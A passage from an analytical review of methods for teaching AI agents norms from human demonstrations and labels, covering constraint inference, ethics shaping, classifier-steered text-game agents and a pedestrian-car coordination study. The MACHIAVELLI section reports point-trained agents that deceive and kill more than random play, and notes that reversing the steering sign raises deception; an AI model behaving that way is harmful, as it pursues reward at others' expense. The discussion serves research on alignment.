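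Here φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory. The product lets the method handle actions that sometimes fail, which the methods of Scobee and Sastry and of Anwar and colleagues do not fully address.

MESC-IRL looks for the penalties that make the demonstrations most likely. Taking the logarithm turns the first part into ω^C · φ(ξ) − ln Z(ω^C), and the outcome probabilities do not depend on the weights. The derivative of ln Z is the average feature total that the model predicts. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to ω^C is therefore the demonstrators' average feature total minus the predicted one. Since ω^N is fixed and ω^R has a minus sign, the gradient for the penalties is the reverse:

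$$\nabla_{\omega^R} L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi(\xi)].$$

The penalty on a feature rises for as long as the model predicts more of that feature than the demonstrators produced.

In the original pharmacy, where the only choices are queueing and stealing, the recordings might show 5% of customers stealing. The likelihood formula has no separate temperature, so τ is effectively 1. With no penalty, the model predicts theft 97% of the time, so the gradient is 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 and the penalty rises. It settles at 6.36, where the predicted rate of theft is also 5%. A few thieves would have prevented Scobee and Sastry's algorithm from finding this norm, but here they help determine the size of the penalty.

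The size of the penalty also depends on how carefully people are assumed to choose. At τ = 2, the same records would give a penalty of 9.31. If nobody stole, no finite penalty would fit best, because a larger one would always make the demonstrations slightly more likely. The result would then depend on when training stopped or on an extra term that keeps penalties small.

Comparing penalties with bans requires a common scale, so Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the step is forbidden:

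$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R^R - \sigma)/\sigma}}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_C^2}{2}}.$$

The two values under the square root are the variances of the rewards without and with the learned constraints. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5, and a penalty of 2σ gives 0.73. A step with no penalty still gets 0.27, so ζ is better understood as a score than as a probability.

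### How MESC-IRL performed

Glazier and colleagues first tested MESC-IRL on Scobee and Sastry's 9 by 9 grid, with absolute bans and actions that never failed. They averaged the results over 10 sets of 100 computer-generated demonstrations and counted a step as banned if ζ was at least 0.6. MESC-IRL produced no more false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, and its predicted trajectories had a similar KL divergence from the demonstrations. In their 2021 paper, Glazier and colleagues reported that its advantage was clearest with few demonstrations. Raising the cut-off for ζ above 0.7 further reduced false constraints but made the predicted trajectories less accurate, because the method then missed real bans.

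The main test used random grids with penalties of 50 points instead of bans, as in the group's comparison of orchestrators. Each straight move lost the agent 4 points. Six cells were blue, six were green and six were constrained, and the start and goal were at least eight moves apart. In one version, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. Glazier and colleagues again used 10 sets of 100 demonstrations. False positives and KL divergence fell sharply with more demonstrations, and the method almost never added a constraint that did not exist.

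That last result depends on a lenient definition of a false positive. A harmless step counted as one only if its score exceeded its true value by more than a set margin. Glazier and colleagues highlight a margin of 0.2 because it gave the lowest false-positive rate. By the formula for ζ, this margin excludes false penalties smaller than about 0.88σ, so the method could have added many of them without affecting the reported rate.

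The test also didn't show whether the method could tell a minor wrong from a serious one, which is the main reason for learning soft constraints, because every true penalty was 50 points. Glazier and colleagues reported missed constraints in 2021 but not in 2022. They argued that demonstrations may contain no information about places that nobody needs to visit.

The transfer test used constraints learned from 50 demonstrations on one grid. On a new grid with a different start, goal, colours and constrained cells, one agent began with those constraints and another started from scratch. Both received 50 demonstrations on the new grid. Over 50 repetitions, the agent with the old constraints learned faster, earned more reward and stayed closer to the new demonstrations.

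This shows that constraints from one grid can help on another, but the first agent had 100 demonstrations in total and the second had only 50. Glazier and colleagues did not test an agent with 100 demonstrations from the new grid, or one that used only the old constraints. The transfer also depended on the features they supplied. Of the 92 features, 81 identified individual cells, and penalties on those were of little use once the constrained cells had moved. Only the remaining 11 features, which represented eight actions and three colour categories, could transfer a norm to the new grid.

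### The cost of assuming a known task reward

Constraint inference is more reliable because it assumes that each person's goal is known, but this also makes its data harder to collect. Wu and Lin could use records of people doing anything, without information about their goals. If the reward assumed in constraint inference leaves out an innocent motive, the algorithm will attribute the resulting behaviour to a norm. For example, if people cross the road to walk in the shade but the assumed reward only favours short routes, the algorithm will infer that the sunny side is forbidden.

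Scobee and Sastry reduced this problem by first recording people without the obstacle, so that IRL could learn their ordinary preferences. This method is harder to apply to moral norms, because nobody can record customers in a pharmacy where the norm against theft doesn't exist.

Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour, so most methods assume a known reward to identify the constraints. Glazier and colleagues leave unknown rewards to future work. More recent methods still assume a known reward, including those in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and in Papadopoulos and Vouros's *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026).

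Even when the reward is known, the same demonstration can fit several sets of bans. For example, a detour around the middle of a room is consistent with a ban on the middle alone, or on the middle and both far corners. Methods usually choose the smallest set of bans that explains the behaviour, but that set may not be the true one.

Demonstrations of several tasks can narrow down what might be forbidden, because someone who crosses a corner on the way to a different goal shows that crossing it is allowed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) develops this approach and proves guarantees for the learned policy's performance and safety, even if the demonstrators do the task imperfectly. The approach is partly the same as Wu and Lin's idea that people with diverse goals reveal the norms they share, except that the designer has to supply a reward for each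 goal.

### Should the result be a ban or a penalty?

A ban and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns 10, the longer one avoids it and earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the longer one. Either a ban on that state or a penalty of 1.5 for entering it would explain their choice. If the longer route earns only 8 in a new environment, an agent with the ban still takes it, but an agent with the penalty takes the shorter route, which is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5.

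MESC-IRL learns penalties, so its agents can break a norm when the reward outweighs the penalty. That is right for a speed limit in an emergency but wrong for a norm that should hold whatever the reward. A learner cannot tell which kind of norm it is dealing with from demonstrations in which breaking the norm would never have gained much.

Penalties are simpler to learn than bans. Anwar and colleagues' method for learning bans involves three nested problems: finding the constraints, deciding how strongly to enforce them, and training a policy under them. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to ordinary IRL. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post about that work, reports that the simpler approach did as well as or better than the nested one on simulated robots. Liu and colleagues accept that the simpler approach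 makes training more stable, but they expect the learned rewards to transfer less well than constraints. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether an inferred reward can replace explicit constraints.

### Larger problems, history and human data

Constraint inference is no longer limited to small grids. Of the 18 lines of work in Liu and colleagues' summary table, 14 handle continuous states or actions, and six are designed for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several objectives, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) extends it to learning without examples of unsafe behaviour.

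The most useful extension for ethics may be to norms that depend on what happened earlier. MESC-IRL and Anwar and colleagues' method both judge one step at a time, so they handle such norms no better than ordinary IRL does. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for the order in which events must happen. Its evaluation transfers the learned constraints to new, randomly generated environments, a demanding test that can reveal false bans.

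Few of these methods have been tested on real people. Anwar and colleagues and Glazier and colleagues used simulated demonstrators, so the main human test is Scobee and Sastry's, with 16 volunteers. Driving may be a good source of further human evidence. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap that drivers leave when merging onto a highway, which can be smaller in slow, dense traffic and should be larger in bad weather. The size of this gap is partly a social norm, and a driver's basic goal is easier to guess than a shopper's.

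## Do these methods carry over to agents that act through text or alongside people?

Counting human actions state by state works only in states that people have already visited. Wu and Lin's milk task had 100 states, so a modest set of records could cover it. Text games are far larger. MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games for measuring unethical behaviour, has 572,322 annotated scenes, according to *BELLS* (2024), a paper on testing safeguards for language models. Ten records per scene would require 5.7 million human choices, and those records would not help in a new game.

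Movement causes the same difficulty. Describing a car and a pedestrian approaching a crossing takes at least four numbers, a position and a speed for each. Dividing each number into 20 steps gives 160,000 states, and including the last second of movement multiplies that total many times.

The usual solution is to replace the table of counts with a learned model that estimates how acceptable an action is from a description of the situation. The model can score an action absent from its training data because the description resembles its training examples, but that resemblance may be misleading. The model always produces a score, even when its training gives little basis for one, whereas a table has no entry for a new situation.

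### Norms from a children's comic

After building Quixote, Riedl and Harrison looked for stories that already came with labels. They and their colleagues chose *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and labelled each sentence by the character it described. Goofus supplies examples of what not to do, which records of human behaviour lack.

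They trained classifiers on half of the sentences. The best one, based on the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time, so the classifier may have learned some of the strip's quirks along with its norms. Without further training, it was 83% and 85% accurate on two unrelated collections of story events. But Frazier and colleagues had removed the events on which their human raters disagreed, so those figures cover only the clear cases.

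In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the classifier to influence agents in three small text worlds. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can also help or annoy teammates. In Superhero World, the hero can stop a bank robbery by beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or take a longer route that relies on favours and persuasion. In Clerk World, a post-office clerk earns points for stamping forms, but each time the clerk helps somebody, one form stops being worth any points.

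The classifier needs sentences, so crowdworkers described each action in their own words, and the researchers kept three descriptions per action. For each description, the classifier produces two scores, L_norm for "normative" and L_non for "non-normative". Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using them:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{GG-pos:}\quad & R = R_{\text{env}} \times L_{\text{norm}} \\
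\text{GG-mix:}\quad & R = R_{\text{env}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\text{non}}) \\
\text{GG-shaped:}\quad & L'_a = L_a \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\text{non}})
\end{aligned}$$

R_env is the task reward. A softmax function (the Boltzmann distribution with τ = 1) turns L_a, the agent's own score for action *a*, into a probability. GG-pos and GG-mix therefore change the reward, while GG-shaped changes only the agent's choice of action.

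Al Nahian and colleagues describe the classifier's output as a second reward alongside the task reward, but GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the two. If helping a customer earns no task reward, the product is zero whatever the classifier's score. That fits the results in Clerk World, where both agents helped almost nobody. In Superhero World, both routes earn task rewards, so multiplying can make the peaceful route worth more, and both agents almost always took it.

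Only the GG-shaped agent regularly helped people in Clerk World, and it reached about 40% of the best task score. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable because each act of helping removes a form, but the score also fell late in training without any increase in helping.

The GG-shaped formula has its own flaw. It multiplies the agent's scores by the classifier's, so the classifier's approval can make a good action less likely when the agent's scores are negative. Suppose the agent scores stamping a form at 2 and helping a customer at 1, so it helps 27% of the time. If the classifier's net scores are 1 for stamping and 2 for helping, both products are 2, and the agent helps half the time. Subtracting 3 from both of the agent's scores leaves its original policy unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences, but the products become −1 and −4, and helping falls to 5%. Adding the classifier's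 scores to the agent's instead would avoid this.

The results in Playground World are also hard to interpret. GG-pos and GG-shaped spent about 40% of their actions on what the researchers counted as normative behaviour, which was any available action that the task didn't require and that didn't make it fail. Taken literally, that definition includes annoying a teammate. The classifier would not have discouraged this either, because its average confidence for "annoy teammates" was 0.345 normative and 0.218 non-normative. For "go south", it was 0.279 normative and 0.365 non-normative.

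The wording of the descriptions also affected the agent's behaviour. With two of the three sets of descriptions, GG-mix strongly preferred the peaceful route in Superhero World. With the third, the classifier misclassified some actions, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones.

The human data here are labels based on which of the comic's characters performs an action, and nobody demonstrated any of the three tasks. The experiments show that judgements learned elsewhere can change what an agent does, but they don't test learning from demonstrations. Al Nahian and colleagues also stress that the comic teaches Western norms. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) adds pictures to the data and introduces the task of identifying which social principle an action follows or breaks. Identifying the principle could make such a classifier's judgements easier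 to check.

### Steering a trained agent through text games

Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier while training each agent. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead take an agent already trained on game points and adjust its choices as it plays. Their method is therefore a form of policy orchestration, with a set of classifiers in place of the constraint policy.

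Each classifier predicts one attribute of an action, such as killing, deception or stealing. Mujtaba and colleagues trained the classifiers on annotated choices from some of the MACHIAVELLI games and used them in others. For every available action, classifier C_k produces a score for attribute *k*. The method converts these scores into a policy and mixes it with the agent's own:

$$P_{\text{attr}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\big(s_i\, C_{k_i}(a)\big), \qquad \pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{RL}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attr}}(a).$$

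N is the number of attributes, and s_i is −1 to reduce an attribute or +1 to increase it. P_RL is the softmax of the trained agent's Q-values. At α = 0 the agent plays only for points, and at α = 1 the classifiers determine every action.

In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and leave him alive. Suppose the trained agent would kill him with probability 0.9 and the classifier's policy would do so with probability 0.05. At α = 0.5, the mixture still kills him 47.5% of the time. (Multiplying the two policies, as Griffith and colleagues did, would lower this to 32%.)

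Sampling from the mixture means making a weighted random choice at every step about which policy acts. In Pac-Man, the orchestrator switched policies when a ghost was scared, but this random choice doesn't depend on whether anything is at stake. If every option in a scene is harmless, the classifier's scores should be roughly equal and its policy close to random. At α = 0.5, the agent would then make about half of its harmless choices almost at random, which loses points without preventing any harm.

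The results are consistent with this. Training an agent for each game takes hours, so Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on only 10 of the 134 games, chosen for their wide range of violations. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to the random agent's, which are set at 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
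| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| The same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 |
| The same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| The same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Language model told to be good | 12.4 | 97 | 108 |
| Oracle with the true annotations | 13.1 | 82 | 34 |

Even α = 0.2 removes 59% of the trained agent's lead over random play. At α = 1, the agent scores no better than random, because nothing in its policy favours actions that earn points.

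The agent with an artificial conscience comes from the paper that introduced MACHIAVELLI. During training, it subtracts a penalty from an action's Q-value only when a classifier's harm score passes a threshold. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces better alignment. This is true for a chosen attribute, since at α = 0.5 an agent steered away from deception deceives less than the agent with the conscience. But for violations overall, the agent with the conscience does as well as their method at α = 0.2 and earns 8.5 more points. Adjusting a finished agent is most useful when retraining is impractical, or when a designer wants to change α or the target attribute later.

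The table also makes the mixed agents look better than they are, because no single agent achieved all the reductions at once. Each attribute score comes from a separate agent steered on that attribute alone, and the "all violations" column averages over those agents. The counts are totals per playthrough, so an agent whose story ends early has less time to commit violations. The language model was LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and its scores are weak evidence about current models.

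Even the oracle, which uses the true annotations, only reduces total violations to 82. This may be partly because the alternative to a serious wrong in these games is often a milder wrong. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, so steering an agent away from murder can make it lie more.

The classifiers raise many false alarms. On average, they caught 89.6% of the actions that had the relevant attribute, but the reported scores for the killing classifier imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged involved killing. False alarms matter less here than they would under an absolute ban, because the method compares the options within a scene, and a false alarm on all of them cancels out. The agent still loses points when the classifier marks down only the useful option. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms in order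 to miss fewer violations.

Changing s_i from −1 to +1 reverses the method's effect. When the researchers made this change to the agents with an artificial conscience, deception rose from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8. Whoever controls the mixture can therefore undo much of the earlier training without changing the agent itself.

People provided labels for this system by judging written actions one at a time. The results show that such judgements can transfer to new stories, but they don't show that a classifier could have learned the same norms by watching people play.

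### Pedestrians, cars and real human partners

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 96 adults doing the same task as their agents, a keyboard game in which a pedestrian and a car approach a crossing on fixed, straight paths. Players can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose points by changing speed, and whoever crosses first gains 50. A collision leaves the driver with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. The average game lasted 6.2 seconds, and the players didn't know who their partner was.

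This produced 3,456 games between people. Ethics shaping would have counted what most players did in each state. Yang and colleagues instead sorted the games by the two players' combined score and looked for what separated the successful encounters from the failures. In the best games, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In worse ones, both sped up before one gave way, and in the worst they crashed. The researchers drew three principles from the comparison:

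- Outcome predictability: it should become clear early who will go first. A neural network estimates the probabilities of the three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first, collision), and their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the uncertainty. In good games, the total uncertainty over time stayed below 5.27.
- Value alignment: one player should claim priority and the other should yield. Each player gets an angle from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism, and the two angles should add up to about 90°.
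- Advantage awareness: the player who starts closer or faster should go first. The car should also be somewhat more assertive, because it loses fewer points in a crash.

The angle measures speed more than values. It compares how fast the two players have been moving, adjusted for the player's current speed. Under the paper's formula, the angles add up to exactly 90° whenever both players are moving at the average human speed, even if they are about to collide, so a sum of 90° is not enough to show that either player is giving way.

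The rule about assertive cars also shows that an effective convention can be unfair. It requires pedestrians to yield because they would suffer more in a crash, but many people would want the opposite rule on a real street.

### What the principles did for language models

Yang and colleagues had five language models take over one player for two seconds at each of 6,924 moments from the recorded games, while the other player's movements replayed as recorded. Given only a description of the task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had a higher estimated collision risk than people and no better chance of going first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite was more likely than people to go first and to crash, and GPT-5.4-Mini was less likely to do either.

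With the three principles in the prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often. Doubao went first more often than people with no added collision risk. GPT still yielded more than people did, but less than it had under any other prompt.

Besides the principles, that prompt included the computed uncertainty and both players' angles at every moment, while the other prompts gave only positions, speeds and quantities derived from them. Some of the improvement may come from these extra measurements, which rely partly on a network trained on the human games. But adding advantage awareness alone, which needs neither measurement, lowered DeepSeek's collision risk. This suggests that the measurements may not explain all of the improvement.

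The language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. Another 24 people then played against the copies. Pairs of a person and the norm-based copy had a combined score nearly four times as high as pairs with the plain-prompt copy, and 43% higher than pairs of people. The human partners also did best with the norm-based copy, averaging 68 points each.

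The fourfold gain owes a lot to a poor baseline, because a single crash takes the combined score to −250. Another prompt told the model to fear collisions more than it wanted to cross first. The copy given this prompt scored within 12% of the norm-based one and also beat human pairs, by about 28%. On these figures, a general instruction to be careful produced roughly 85% of the norm-based prompt's improvement over the plain prompt.

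The human benchmark may also be low, because Yang and colleagues paid the original players according to their rank, which gave them a reason to compete as well as coordinate. The 43% shows that the agent and its partner outscored those pairs, but not that the agent coordinates better than people who are trying to help each other.

### Did imitation fail?

Yang and colleagues also trained four networks to imitate the human players directly, which is the most relevant test for learning from demonstrations. One network learned from all the games, and the other three learned from progressively better selections. None of the four performed as well as the norm-based copy in simulated games among the agents. The network trained only on the best encounters did worst, which the researchers attribute to its training data having no examples of a player recovering from a bad start.

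The researchers tested only one small network design, which is too little to support their conclusion that trajectory imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. They didn't try inverse reinforcement learning or constraint inference. The three principles also came from human trajectories, once the researchers had added the scores and compared good games with bad ones. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that records of behaviour become more useful when they include failures and someone knows which ones failed.

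A further test brings the study close to ethics shaping. Yang and colleagues trained one reinforcement-learning agent on the task and another with extra reward terms for the norms:

$$r^{\text{norm}} = r^{\text{task}} + 0.01\,\frac{\Delta W}{100} - 0.01\,\max(0,\,E - 5.27) - 0.02\,\frac{|S - 90|}{90}.$$

ΔW is the change in the two players' expected combined score, E is the accumulated uncertainty, and S is the sum of the players' angles. Unlike the extra term in ethics shaping, these terms come from stated principles and apply in every state, including those no player visited.

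The agent with the extra terms finished training with a collision probability of about 0.05, compared with about 0.15 for the other. In a tournament of ten agents, it had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. But its r^task also put twice the weight on predicted collisions, and the ΔW term rewards joint success directly. Either change could explain some of the difference. The formula also has no separate term for advantage awareness, so this test provides little evidence about that principle.

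All of these results come from one game with two straight paths and two keys. Real pedestrians can stop, step back, wave a driver on or look for eye contact. A real crash also injures people, while a crash in the game only deducts points. Yang and colleagues expect their approach to extend to delivery robots and other machines that work around people, but they have not tested it there. The threshold of 5.27 would also have to be measured again for any new task.

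## What happens when the demonstrators themselves behave badly or unevenly?

Ethics shaping and policy orchestration both treat what people did as evidence of what an agent ought to do. Wu and Lin state the assumption behind this, which is that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances. Without that assumption, a count of human actions shows only what people usually do.

What people usually do can differ from what they think they ought to do. Psychologists call the first a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm. People avoid trampling children and also think they should, but a driver may break the speed limit every day and still tell a learner not to. Demonstrations record only what people do, so an agent can learn the injunctive norm from them only where people follow it.

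The assumption must also be stronger than Wu and Lin's wording suggests. Ethics shaping fits a separate human policy for every state, so it needs most people to behave well in each state where a norm applies, including those where behaving well takes time or effort. Most human behaviour may well be ethical without meeting this requirement, because most of the day offers few chances to do wrong.

Demonstrators can mislead an agent in three ways. Most of them may share a bad habit. The sample may leave out people with different norms, whose conduct then looks deviant. Or most demonstrators may behave well while some make mistakes or act selfishly. A remedy for one problem may not help with another.

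### A stop sign that most drivers ignore

Suppose 100 drivers reach a stop sign at an empty crossroads. The law requires a full stop, but only 40 drivers stop and the other 60 slow down and roll through. The average count is 50, so the centred counts are −10 for stopping and +10 for rolling. With C = 0.95, Wu and Lin's formula gives

$$\Pr\nolimits_H(\text{stop}) = \frac{19^{-10}}{19^{10} + 19^{-10}} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-26}.$$

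Two-fifths of the drivers obeyed the law by stopping, but the fitted policy stops with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁶. The formula exaggerates majorities, so the policy almost always breaks the law.

With both scales at 1, an agent that stops half the time loses 28.75 for stopping and gains 28.75 for rolling. The penalty for stopping grows as the agent becomes more law-abiding, and an agent that stops 99% of the time loses 58.2 at each stop.

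Fitting the human policy with plain shares, after adding one to each count, would prevent this particular result. The table compares the two ways of fitting the policy, using an agent that starts out undecided and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Drivers who stop, out of 100 | Wu and Lin's formula | Plain shares |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Rewards stopping, penalizes rolling | Rewards stopping, penalizes rolling |
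| 60 | Rewards stopping, penalizes rolling | No shaping |
| 40 | Penalizes stopping, rewards rolling | No shaping |
| 5 | Penalizes stopping, rewards rolling | Penalizes stopping, rewards rolling |

With plain shares, the agent in the 40-driver case no longer learns to break the law, but it doesn't learn to obey it either. If nearly every driver rolls through, the agent learns to do the same under both versions.

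Policy orchestration has a similar problem. Suppose one of the features for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is "came to a full stop", which averages 0.4 across the drivers. A policy that maximizes a fixed reward will normally either always stop (1) or never stop (0), and 0 is closer to 0.4. The constraint policy π_C therefore rolls through. If the task rewards speed, the reward policy π_R does too, and then no value of λ will make the agent stop. The log might show π_C in control at the crossroads, which an observer could mistake for good behaviour. A designer could inspect the candidate rewards and choose one that makes the agent stop, but would need to know already that it should stop.

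Constraint inference does somewhat better because it compares what drivers do with what they would do without a norm. Suppose rolling saves time worth 2 points, and the temperature is 1. The maximum-entropy model predicts that 88% of drivers would roll through if no norm existed. Only 60% did, so MESC-IRL, the method of Glazier and colleagues, would infer a penalty of 1.59 for rolling. It would detect the norm even though most drivers broke it.

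The penalty is still too small to change the agent's behaviour. Rolling remains 0.41 points better than stopping, so every reward-maximizing agent trained on these drivers will roll every time, even though only 60% of the drivers have that habit. The designer can at least see the penalty and raise it.

### When the sample leaves people out

In some places, patients at a clinic form a line. In others, each new arrival asks who came last, then sits down and remembers whom to follow. Both customs are fair. Suppose half of a town's residents ask and sit, but the recordings come from a district where only 5 patients in 100 do.

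Under Wu and Lin's formula, the agent receives a large penalty for sitting down. Using plain shares doesn't help, because the corrected share of 5.9% is still below the threshold of 0.1. Recordings from the whole town would solve the problem, but more recordings from the same district would only make the false norm look better established.

IRL leads to the same conclusion if "sat down while waiting" is one of its features, because the recorded patients rarely did this. If the designer left that feature out, the inferred reward can't represent the difference. That would be harmless in the clinic, but the same omission could hide a norm that matters to a minority.

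Better sampling helps only when the sample misrepresents the population. If only 5% of the whole town asks and sits, even a perfect sample will produce the same penalty, because the mistake is in treating a rare custom as a wrong one.

### Mistakes and self-interest

Both methods work best when lapses are rare and scattered. If 95 drivers stop and 5 don't, ethics shaping still favours stopping. MESC-IRL can also handle a few lapses, as it did with the few thieves in the pharmacy. Noothigattu and colleagues tested only this mild kind of fault, by making their simulated Pac-Man demonstrators act at random 3% of the time.

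Real lapses are less evenly spread. People cut corners when they are late, when the gain is large or when they think nobody is looking. In those situations most demonstrators may behave badly, and adding more demonstrations then reinforces the wrong behaviour in the agent, as at the stop sign.

### How often do people follow the norms they accept?

British drivers obey the speed limit much more often on some roads than on others. In recent years, the Department for Transport has found close to half of cars above the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic, but only about one in ten on single-carriageway roads with the 60 mph national limit. The counts come from places where drivers can choose their speed, so they don't represent all traffic. They suggest, though, that an agent trained on the same population of drivers could learn to obey the limit on one kind of road and break it on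 another.

In the best-known study of helping, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson asked seminary students to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who was working for the researchers. Of the students told they had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those told they had just enough time and 10% of those told they were already late.

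Sixteen of the 40 students helped. With 16 helpers and 24 non-helpers, Wu and Lin's formula would give helping a probability of about 1 in 17 billion. The agent would receive a penalty for helping and a reward for walking past, although helping an injured person is one of Wu and Lin's examples of universal ethics.

The groups were small, and some students may not have realized that the man needed help, so the exact percentages mean little. The effect of hurry matters more here. A designer could add hurry to the state, so that the agent learned separately from people who were in a hurry and people who were not. But an agent that loses a point at every step would always count as hurried, so it would learn from the people who walked past.

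Society may hold machines to a stricter standard than human drivers. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States after the road-safety regulator objected to a driver-assistance feature that, under certain conditions, let cars roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had designed the feature to do this, so the case is not evidence that software picked up the habit from drivers. But it means that common practice among drivers is a poor defence for an agent that learned to break a traffic law.

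The majority assumption seems safest for serious, active harms, such as assault, which few people commit in any situation. It is weaker for minor rules and duties to help, because following them takes time and people who ignore them rarely face consequences. In ethics shaping, the penalties for rare acts are therefore better justified than the rewards for common ones.

### Does variety in people's goals cancel the bias?

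Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inherits the biases of its data. In their hypothetical example, a shop charges 30 dollars for a trinket that is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can buy the trinket, or steal it and risk a 100-dollar punishment. Buying is worth 30, and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent steals if that chance is below about 30%. A second agent that learned from the first by IRL would also learn to steal.

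The example shows what happens if the demonstrators are thieves, but not how often real demonstrators are. Arnold and colleagues also ask who trains the system and with what material. They argue that an IRL system is hard to correct afterwards because it has no explicit rule that someone could change by talking to it.

Wu and Lin reply that ethics shaping avoids the problem if the recorded people have diverse goals, because their non-ethical biases will then be small and the norms that most of them follow will remain.

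Using demonstrators with different goals works well against biases that come from a particular goal, as when the joggers make standing still look unethical. It also helps with individual lapses if people with different goals make different mistakes.

A variety of goals helps less with an unrepresentative sample, because it doesn't guarantee a variety of people. Wu and Lin suggest recording shoppers and wanderers in a commercial district, but those people may have hundreds of different errands and still come from the same few neighbourhoods.

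The reply fails when most people share a bad habit. Drivers, for example, roll through stop signs on the way to work, to school and to the beach. Ethics shaping identifies a norm as behaviour that doesn't depend on people's goals, so the more varied the drivers' destinations, the more their habit looks like a norm. Wu and Lin address this problem by assuming that most people obey a universal ethical code.

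### Can behaviour reveal which actions are mistakes?

A learner could avoid copying bad behaviour if it could tell when people were acting against their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot determine this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, impatience and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out both parts. For a driver who always rolls through stop signs, at least four explanations fit perfectly:

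- The driver wants to obey the law but is too impatient to do it.
- The driver wants to roll through and is perfectly rational.
- The driver wants nothing, and would roll through whatever the reward was.
- The driver wants to stop and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Watching the driver at more crossroads won't eliminate any of these explanations, because each can predict the same behaviour everywhere. This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity in IRL, which an observer can partly resolve by watching an optimal agent in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result showing that if the learner makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever policy it adopts, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

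Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A short program can turn any policy into the explanation "the person wants to do exactly this". The sensible explanation, a law-abiding but impatient driver, takes longer to describe because it has to specify the impatience. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. This part of the argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language.

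The authors connect their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. A learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation. Examples are "most people behave ethically" and the usual IRL assumption that demonstrators are nearly rational. Since every method needs such an assumption, the fair criticism of Wu and Lin is that theirs is false in some of the situations where an agent would rely on it.

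Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share normative assumptions. A designer could try to build those assumptions into the agent.

### How much harm does a wrong model of people do?

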